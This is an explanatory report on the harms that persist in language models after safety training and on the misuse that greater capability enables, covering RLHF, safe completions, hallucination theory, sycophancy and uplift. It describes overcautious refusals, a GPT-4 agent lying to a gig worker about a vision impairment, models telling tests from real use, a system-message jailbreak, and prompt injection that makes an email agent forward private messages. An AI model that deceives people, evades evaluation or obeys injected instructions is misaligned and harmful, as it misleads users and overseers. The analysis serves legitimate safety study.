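# Harms that remain in language models after safety training, and new misuse that comes with greater capability

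## What safety training changes and what it leaves

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published when the model was released in March 2023, warns that GPT-4 poses similar risks to smaller language models, "such as generating harmful advice, buggy code, or inaccurate information", and that its additional capabilities lead to "new risk surfaces". The report then describes the work OpenAI did to make the model safe.

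The warning contains two claims. The first is that some harms survive safety training, which follows the text-predicting stage and makes harmful or false output less likely. The second is that a more capable model can do kinds of damage that a weaker one could not. The link between capability and misuse predates 2023. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, warned that the potential for misuse grows as machine-written text gets better.

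### How developers train a model to be safer

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in text from the internet and from licensed sources. Most of what the model can do seems to come from this stage, because OpenAI found that it did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before the later training as after it. Models learn harmful knowledge in the same way as useful knowledge, and developers can only partly filter it out. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed documents that its classifiers and a word list marked as probably erotic.

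The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's report on the model's tests, risks and protections at release, describes the process. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how the average contractor would rate an answer, and an algorithm then adjusts GPT-4 towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI includes safety in this training by instructing contractors to reward refusals of some kinds of request and appropriate handling of medical or legal questions.

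OpenAI reports that RLHF made its models much safer but left faults. Where the instructions to contractors were vague, the model might still give advice on committing crimes. It also refused or needlessly hedged legitimate requests. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version declined to give information on harmful products and lectured the user about smoking. The later version kept a short warning and suggested discount retailers and duty-free shops.

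OpenAI added rule-based reward models to correct both faults. Each is GPT-4 working as a classifier with a written rubric. It reads an answer, with or without the prompt, and classifies it as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that is not a refusal. The training rewards refusals on prompts that OpenAI knows to be harmful and answers on prompts that it knows to be safe. To help GPT-4 distinguish the two kinds of prompt, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into nearly identical harmless ones, and used the same classifiers to make sure that GPT-4 did not refuse those.

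*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions that a researcher would write for human raters. For a request that the model should refuse, the instructions might give 7 points to a short apology with a statement of inability, subtract a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and give any answer with disallowed content a score of 1. Rules like these produce rankings of answers. The method uses the rankings to fit a safety score that depends only on simple propositions about the answer, and developers combine that score with a reward model that measures only helpfulness.

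All of this still taught the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily the sorting goes wrong. The OpenAI team gave o3, which the company had trained to refuse, two wordings of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model gave a full answer with component specifications when the question was phrased as a dry engineering problem, but flatly refused when it was phrased as "tell me how to", although both wordings requested the same information. The question is dual use because both people who stage firework displays and people who build bombs have reason to ask it.

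Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of guessing at the asker. The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines the choice. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

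*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that plainly breaks policy has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal has *s* = 1 but a low *h*, so its reward is also small. Pointing the user to a safe alternative counts as helpful, so the model can get a higher reward by doing that than by just refusing. With invented scores for *h* × *s*, a detailed recipe might get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation with good pointers 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. OpenAI trained GPT-5 in this way, and in response to the firework question it withheld the numbers and directed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed technicians.

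OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than whether the prompt seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model still refuses a user who states an intention to hurt someone, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

The evidence for the method comes from OpenAI itself, but it includes a comparison of two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who had not seen the company's policy, judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. Most of the gain was therefore in helpfulness,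 though reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. About one answer in ten was still unsafe or borderline unsafe in their judgment. A comparison of GPT-5 with o3 on 620 biology prompts also found that unsafe answers had become less severe. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried moderate or high potential for harm, against 42.7% of o3's, but those two models differ in much besides safety training. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure for harmful requests.

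### Safeguards around the model

None of these steps reliably removes what the model learned in its initial training. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4 system card that the original model's capabilities, including its potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent" after the later training. Prompts written to bring them out are called jailbreaks, and they can succeed with the right wording. One of the most effective against GPT-4 used the system message, where developers normally set the model's behaviour. It told the model to adopt the outlook of a misogynist subculture for academic purposes, and GPT-4 complied.

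Developers therefore put safeguards around the model. In 2023 OpenAI set usage policies, used classifiers and human reviewers to catch violations, and responded with warnings, suspensions and bans. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), on the preparations for releasing the company's flagship model GPT-6 Astra, describes further safeguards in place by September 2026: a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company considers high-risk, restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and monitors that can halt the model in the middle of a task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers most of the same safeguards and finds weaknesses throughout. In the table, which combines the two accounts, an agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code runner.

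| Safeguard | How it works | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Screen prompts and answers for harmful content | Need extra computing power; some attacks get past them |
| Usage monitoring | Looks for signs of malicious use, so that the developer can cut off the user | Misses some misuse, and can get in the way of safety research |
| Restricted access | Reserves the most dangerous abilities for approved users | Creates friction for legitimate work, including defensive security |
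| Limits on agents | Confine an agent to a closed environment, or stop it when an action looks unauthorised | Rule out some useful tasks and interrupt harmless ones |
| Human oversight | Lets a person check or override decisions | People trust the system too much, and are often too slow |

The usual remedy is to stack the layers, so that a request the model's training fails to stop still has to get past a filter and a monitor. This works only where the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal parameters the developer has published, can run it without the filter or the monitor. Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how well anyone can protect such models.

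### What the launch figures measured

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for disallowed content. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4* (2023), lists this figure as a result of internal evaluations. GPT-4 also followed company policy 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

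The models have changed since, but developers still report relative gains of this kind, which leave out both the starting rate and the number of requests. Suppose a model answers 10 in every 100 disallowed requests and receives a million of them a month. It gives 100,000 harmful answers a month. If its successor cuts the rate by 82%, to 1.8 in 100, but receives ten million disallowed requests a month, it gives 180,000. The total number of harmful answers rises even though each request is far less likely to succeed.

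Multiplying a published failure rate by the volume of traffic would not give the true number of failures either. The system card describes the prompts behind the policy figures as challenging, and failure rates on hard prompts overstate failures in ordinary use. OpenAI gives the same caution about its 2026 tests. The toxicity result is an absolute rate, about 1 in 137, but it applies to sentence fragments, not conversations.

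An answer about a drug can follow every rule on sensitive topics and still get the dose wrong. It would count as a success in the 29% figure, which measures only compliance with policy. The later training also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, and OpenAI warned that users might trust the model too much.

### Two meanings of "harmful advice"

The phrase "harmful advice" in OpenAI's warning is ambiguous. It could mean wrong guidance given to someone with chest pain, or accurate guidance given to someone planning an attack. The system card uses "advice" for both medical questions and attack planning. Making a model more accurate reduces the first kind of harm but increases the second.

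Researchers had distinguished misinformation from malicious use before GPT-4 existed. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. They classed bad medical and legal advice as misinformation, and put fraud, disinformation campaigns and code for viruses or weapons under malicious uses. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database built from many such classifications, started from their scheme, including the criterion that misinformation harms arise "without malicious intent of the user".

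The rest of this report distinguishes residual harm from misuse by the user's intent. *Residual harm* is harm that a model still does after safety training to people who use it in good faith, or to others through them. *Misuse* is use of a model by someone who intends harm. Average error rates are informative about residual harm because good-faith users mostly see the model's typical behaviour, but they can understate the risk of misuse because a hostile user can try a hundred wordings and needs only one to work.

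Some cases fall between residual harm and misuse. A programmer asks in good faith for code, gets code with a security hole, and an attacker later finds the hole. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an honest user's agent reads them and carries them out, so the attacker never uses the model directly. Sometimes nobody intends the harm, as when a model takes unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI plans for this separately from malicious users, and the resulting damage belongs with residual harm.

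Self-harm is probably the hardest case to classify as either residual harm or misuse. Someone who asks about methods may well intend harm, but only to themselves, and treating them as an adversary would be a mistake. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra include long conversations on self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. It seems more sensible to count a model's failure to help a person in crisis as residual harm, although the text often doesn't show who is asking or why.

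### What each kind of evidence can measure

Theory can explain why errors persist and which new routes to harm greater capability might open, but measuring how often these harms occur requires tests. Developers can test a model before release and with its outer safeguards switched off, which shows what the training alone achieved, but they also choose the questions and decide what to publish. Outside testers choose their own questions, though many can reach only the version on sale. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a newer problem for both groups because a dangerous ability may not show up in the results.

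Experiments with people are needed to find out whether a model's answers help a patient make a better decision or a novice get further with a dangerous task, because tests of the answers alone don't measure these effects. For misuse, the main measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when a model helps, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. Such experiments are slow, and the models in them may be out of date by the time the results appear.

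Records from models in use, such as incident reports and account bans by developers, are the only evidence of harm that has actually happened. They cover only what someone noticed and chose to disclose, and they usually omit the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate. Bengio and colleagues find that harm from scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but its prevalence is largely unmeasured.

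## Why errors and unsafe answers survive training

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would still make false statements if its training text contained none. The paper also argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards developers for leaving the problem in place. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

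### Why error-free text still produces errors

The argument compares writing valid statements with classifying statements as valid or not. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that rarely writes falsehoods must give them low probability, and anyone could use those probabilities to separate true statements from false ones. So where classification errors are unavoidable, the model will also make errors when it writes.

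The proof turns any language model into a classifier. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. Build a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and the other half are random picks from *E*. Then label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. For every model,

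*g* ≥ 2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- *g* is the probability that a statement from the model is an error.
- *c* is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors.
- *δ* concerns the statements above the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

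The classifier wrongly accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), so the model produces it at least twice as often as the test does. The classifier wrongly rejects a valid statement when the model gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. If *δ* is small, the model puts about as much total probability below this threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 also applies here because valid statements make up only half of the test.

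Suppose the training text omits a person's birthday, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date's probability is 1/365, below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything, including the right date, and gets half of the test wrong. With *δ* at zero, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

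The quantity *δ* is a loose measure of *calibration*, the match between confidence and frequency. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues show that standard training on text pushes *δ* towards zero. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple corrections. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time.

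### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters only where the classifier cannot avoid errors. A model can learn spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur throughout the training text, but it cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

For facts like these the paper uses the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of observations that have occurred only once. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably never appear at all. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from its text-predicting stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound, which holds with at least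 99% probability, is

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has (364 for birthdays). With *s* = 0.2, *δ* = 0 and a billion examples, the bound is about 0.19. With a million examples it is only about 0.08, so the rule of thumb needs a very large training set. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly *s*, which means that nobody could derive a much higher bound from the same assumptions.

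Some well-known hallucinations don't fit this account. Models have often invented references, but few publications should be singletons, because authors list them on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, suggests that the cause may be a poor internal representation, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is similar. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but no model can work out a birthday that was missing from its training data.

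Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, though not all of them weaken the conclusion. Real training text contains errors, which would only add to the model's own. The singleton bound assumes that the right answer to each question is random, is unrelated to the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. Many real facts are less arbitrary. For example, a person's country is a good clue to their language. The mathematics also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

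The most important assumption is calibration, because the bound applies only to models with a small *δ*. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated by the theorem's standard because its output is nothing like the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models trained solely to predict text. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

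### How scoring rewards guessing

They attribute the limited success of that later training to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model therefore gets its best expected score by always guessing, however small its chance of being right.

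The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), so the same 30% guess earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

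| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

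The *Nature* version shows the effect with two small OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is better on accuracy alone, but with a point deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models were told to guess because errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

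Kalai and colleagues then tested a remedy on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to drop the check. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including a penalty of zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

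The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores count against a useful fix. It is weaker evidence on why hallucinations persist, because the researchers did not train any models and relied instead on the plausible claim that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind. Stating penalties in a test also makes it less like ordinary use, since users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. Some developers already penalise errors. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

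### Whether better incentives would be enough

*Incentives or Ontology* (2025), a direct reply to the preprint, rejects the idea that bad incentives cause hallucination. It argues that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and from the statistical way such a model represents the world. On this view, changing the incentives could affect how often models hallucinate, but only an additional component outside the transformer could remove the cause.

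The program with a database and a calculator isn't a transformer, so it doesn't answer this objection. The SimpleQA results are more relevant. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers about a quarter as often as o4-mini, so the rate varies widely among broadly similar models. But GPT-5-mini still got one question in five wrong, and nobody has shown that better scoring would bring the figure close to zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position in between, which seems to fit the evidence best. It argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that right-or-wrong grading adds to it. It also applies this criticism of grading to the reward models developers use in training.

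Kalai and Santosh Vempala, two of the 2025 paper's four authors, had proved a bound in 2024 for a simpler setting with no prompts and no option to abstain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this earlier framework counts a statement as true only if it appears in the distribution of documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it stated something that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement were correct. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting *E* be any set of errors, including statements that are actually false, but it has to assume that the training text contains none of these errors.

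Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### Calibration before and after later training

A model that sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong would do less damage. Researchers often measure how far a model falls short of this with the *expected calibration error*. They sort the model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports such gaps on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's average confidence was 96%, it was right 93%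 of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after the later training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

The type of training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. One had only learned to predict text, the second had also learned to imitate good answers, and the third had then learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that a model does best at prediction and imitation when it gives each answer its true probability, which isn't the case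 for preference training. GPT-4's later training also used preferences, so the explanation may apply there too, although the experiment covered only one family of small models.

Newer models were evaluated on different tests, so their results can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 figures. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores when the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points and the models did not use the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most models on it had calibration errors above 70%. All of them answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, and high confidence on questions that hard is nearly always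 misplaced.

Calibration error also doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated. A model that learns to withhold doubtful answers has to move away from the frequencies in its training text, so it loses some calibration in the theorem's sense as it hallucinates less. The harmful kind of miscalibration is giving a doubtful answer with high confidence.

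### Why advice and code go wrong

Advice and code can be bad without containing false statements, so neither the bound nor the scoring argument fully explains them. Part of the reason is that developers never completely specify what they want. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors had gaps, and where instructions don't cover a case, the model learns whatever the contractors prefer. Even for factual questions, OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but not by how much. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right amount depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

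Whether an answer is harmful also depends on facts missing from the conversation. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment of harmful content left out the context of use, which often determines whether content does harm. It therefore concentrated on content that could be harmful in any context. This approach works better for hate speech than for advice. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most people with back pain but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. If the user doesn't mention the disease, a contractor who sees only the conversation will approve the answer, and the model will learn to give it.

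A model trained on people's approval can also win it by agreeing with them. If raters even slightly prefer answers that match their own views, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. Researchers call the resulting tendency *sycophancy*. OpenAI noted in 2023 that GPT-4 might repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, and that this can get worse as models grow. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* warns that sycophancy is especially dangerous when scientists ask a model to criticise their interpretation of results, because its agreement reinforces their existing bias. Agreement can also reinforce the belief of a patient who has already settled on a diagnosis.

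Running a model's code can fail to reveal security holes, because the usual tests check whether a program does what it should, and a security hole lets it do something it should not. SWE-bench, an influential benchmark of real software problems, accepts a fix if it passes the project's unit tests, which check small parts of a program. Suppose a model writes a login page that inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command. The page works for every ordinary name and password, so it passes, although an attacker could type a command into the name field. A developer who rewards the model for passing such tests gives this page the same credit as a secure one. The model has presumably also learned from insecure code in its training text, just as it learns false claims from that text.

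Accurate answers to dangerous questions survive training for a different reason than errors do. Safety training makes unsafe output less likely but does not erase the underlying knowledge. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supports this view.

### Fewer errors and more trust

This suggests that errors will become rarer without disappearing. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card says that hallucinations can, counterintuitively, become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Users who find that a model is right about subjects they know start to believe it about subjects they don't. The danger is *overreliance*, or trusting a model's output more than its accuracy warrants, so that errors go unchecked.

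A more accurate model can leave more errors uncaught if its users check its answers less. The share of answers that are uncaught errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that users miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users miss 20% of those errors. Then 2% of all answers are uncaught errors. If a better model gets only 3% wrong, but its users have stopped checking and miss 80% of the errors, the figure rises to 2.4%. The better model would still be an improvement if users missed fewer than two thirds of its errors.

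OpenAI's claim may mean that users are more likely to miss each remaining hallucination, which is true whenever they check less. A stronger reading is that total harm rises, which requires the share of hallucinations that users miss to grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. The system card's reasoning about trust supports the weaker reading much better than the stronger.

Better calibration might help users decide which answers to check. But *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate the confidence of post-trained models, warns that this may also increase trust in answers that can still be wrong.

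To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to give similar people the same tasks with models of different accuracy, then measure both the error rate and the share of errors people miss. Benchmarks measure only the error rate, and trials of overreliance mostly concern the missed share. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of trust from that of difficulty, because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. They could give some people an accurate model and others a poor one for a few weeks, then show everyone the same answers with planted errors. If the people who had used the accurate model missed more errors, trust would be the likely cause.

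They would also need to record what happened after each uncaught error. A wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong film release date, and people may bring more serious questions to a model they trust. If they do, the harm could grow even while the share of uncaught errors fell.

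## Why greater capability opens new routes to misuse

A model's mistakes hinder people who intend harm. Before the release of GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside experts to test what the model could tell someone seeking unconventional weapons. They found that many answers were vague or impractical, and that some contained factual errors that could have delayed or sabotaged the work. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong. Greater accuracy removes this obstacle, though how much that matters depends on what these people could have done without the model.

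### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift compares the same person's chance of success under two conditions:

uplift = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success with other tools)

If someone has a 10% chance of completing a task with other tools, such as search engines, textbooks and existing software, and a 15% chance with a model, the model provides 5 percentage points of uplift. This figure can be negative, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label.

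Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide performance with the model by performance without it, rather than subtract. A rise from 1 in a million to 5 in a million and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but the first adds almost nothing to the chance of success and the second adds 40 percentage points. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny. A small trial could produce the same warning by chance if nobody in the comparison group succeeded.

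Developers also have to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for making "material uplift" its threshold without defining how much uplift counts as material.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds for society as a whole. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it for open-weight models as the extra risk from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. A simple way to write it is

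marginal risk = *n*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀*h*₀

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm from a success, with the model (1) and without it (0). Uplift covers only the change in *p*.

Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state their assumptions. They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse left out part of this analysis. In a preliminary assessment, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. They judged the added risk from fake intimate images to be considerable, because people without technical skill could now make sexualised pictures of a specific person.

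The measured increase in an attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on the baseline. If five successive models each add 2 percentage points, each developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, even though the total increase is 10 points.

A model's answer can be alarming even if it gives the user little uplift, or added ability to cause harm. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team mostly from Amazon, had people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model and others used only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the team confirmed material uplift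 only for radiological attacks. The experts graded only the plans, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could have carried one out.

Answers that look harmless on their own can also greatly help someone complete a harmful task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) paired Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model from Anthropic, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model. The weaker model turned a harmful task into related harmless ones, the stronger model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions to complete the original task. Checking only the stronger model's answers would not have revealed the misuse. The pair succeeded in 43% of attempts to generate vulnerable code, while neither model exceeded 3% alone.

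### How each route works

The most discussed route is that a model can reduce the skill an attacker needs. Much dangerous information is public but scattered and written for specialists. A model can collect it, explain it in plain language and criticise the user's plan. When OpenAI compared GPT-4 with search engines, GPT-4 sometimes cut research time by several hours with no loss of accuracy. The company expected this to be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

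When each attempt takes less effort, total harm can increase even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. Suppose a fraudster writes 1,000 emails by hand and deceives 0.5% of the recipients, or 5 people. With a model, he sends 100,000 emails and deceives only 0.1%, or 100 people, which is 20 times as many victims. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues similarly found that AI's largest role in cyberattacks was in scaling up the preparatory stages.

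Experts benefit differently from novices because they can recognise and discard bad suggestions. If one idea in 20 is good and an expert needs ten minutes to check each, she will find a good one in a little over three hours on average. A novice who can't tell them apart may waste months on the other 19. This route to misuse was barely open in 2023, when GPT-4 was worse than existing tools at finding new software flaws and testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. Trials with novices can't show how much experts gain. Gupta and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a completed degree in the relevant science. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the joint performance of person and model by that of whichever does better alone, so that a result above 1 means the two achieved more together than either could separately.

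When a model only gives advice, the user still has to do the work, but an agent can do much of it. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found related compounds that were for sale, and OpenAI noted that someone could repeat the process with a dangerous compound. Agents can also recruit people. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, GPT-4 asked a worker on a gig platform to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. It still failed at the test's larger goal of copying itself and acquiring resources without help.

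More capable models also write more persuasive text. Propagandists and fraudsters once had to choose between sending one message to thousands of people and writing personal messages to a few, but a model can write personal messages to thousands. OpenAI's testers thought that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. According to Inside Privacy, Bengio and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their views after interacting with models that used more computing power, but that there was still little evidence of large-scale manipulation.

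Models can identify private people by combining facts that reveal little separately. Suppose that in a city of a million people, one in 100 shares a target's occupation, one in 50 belongs to the same age group and neighbourhood, and one in 200 has the same hobby. If these facts are unrelated, only about one person fits all three. An investigator could always do this by hand, but the time it took protected most people. GPT-4 could already connect a university email address with a phone number from the same state by reasoning about the university's location.

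Prompt injection lets an attacker use someone else's agent. It works because the agent receives both its user's request and the contents of web pages as text, and can't always tell which instructions come from the user. An agent with access to the user's email may therefore obey a hidden instruction to forward private messages. Refusal training offers limited protection because forwarding a message is an ordinary request. Greater capability increases the danger because people give capable agents more access, and because these agents can complete longer hidden instructions. Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when nobody detects the attack.

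### How small gains add up over many steps

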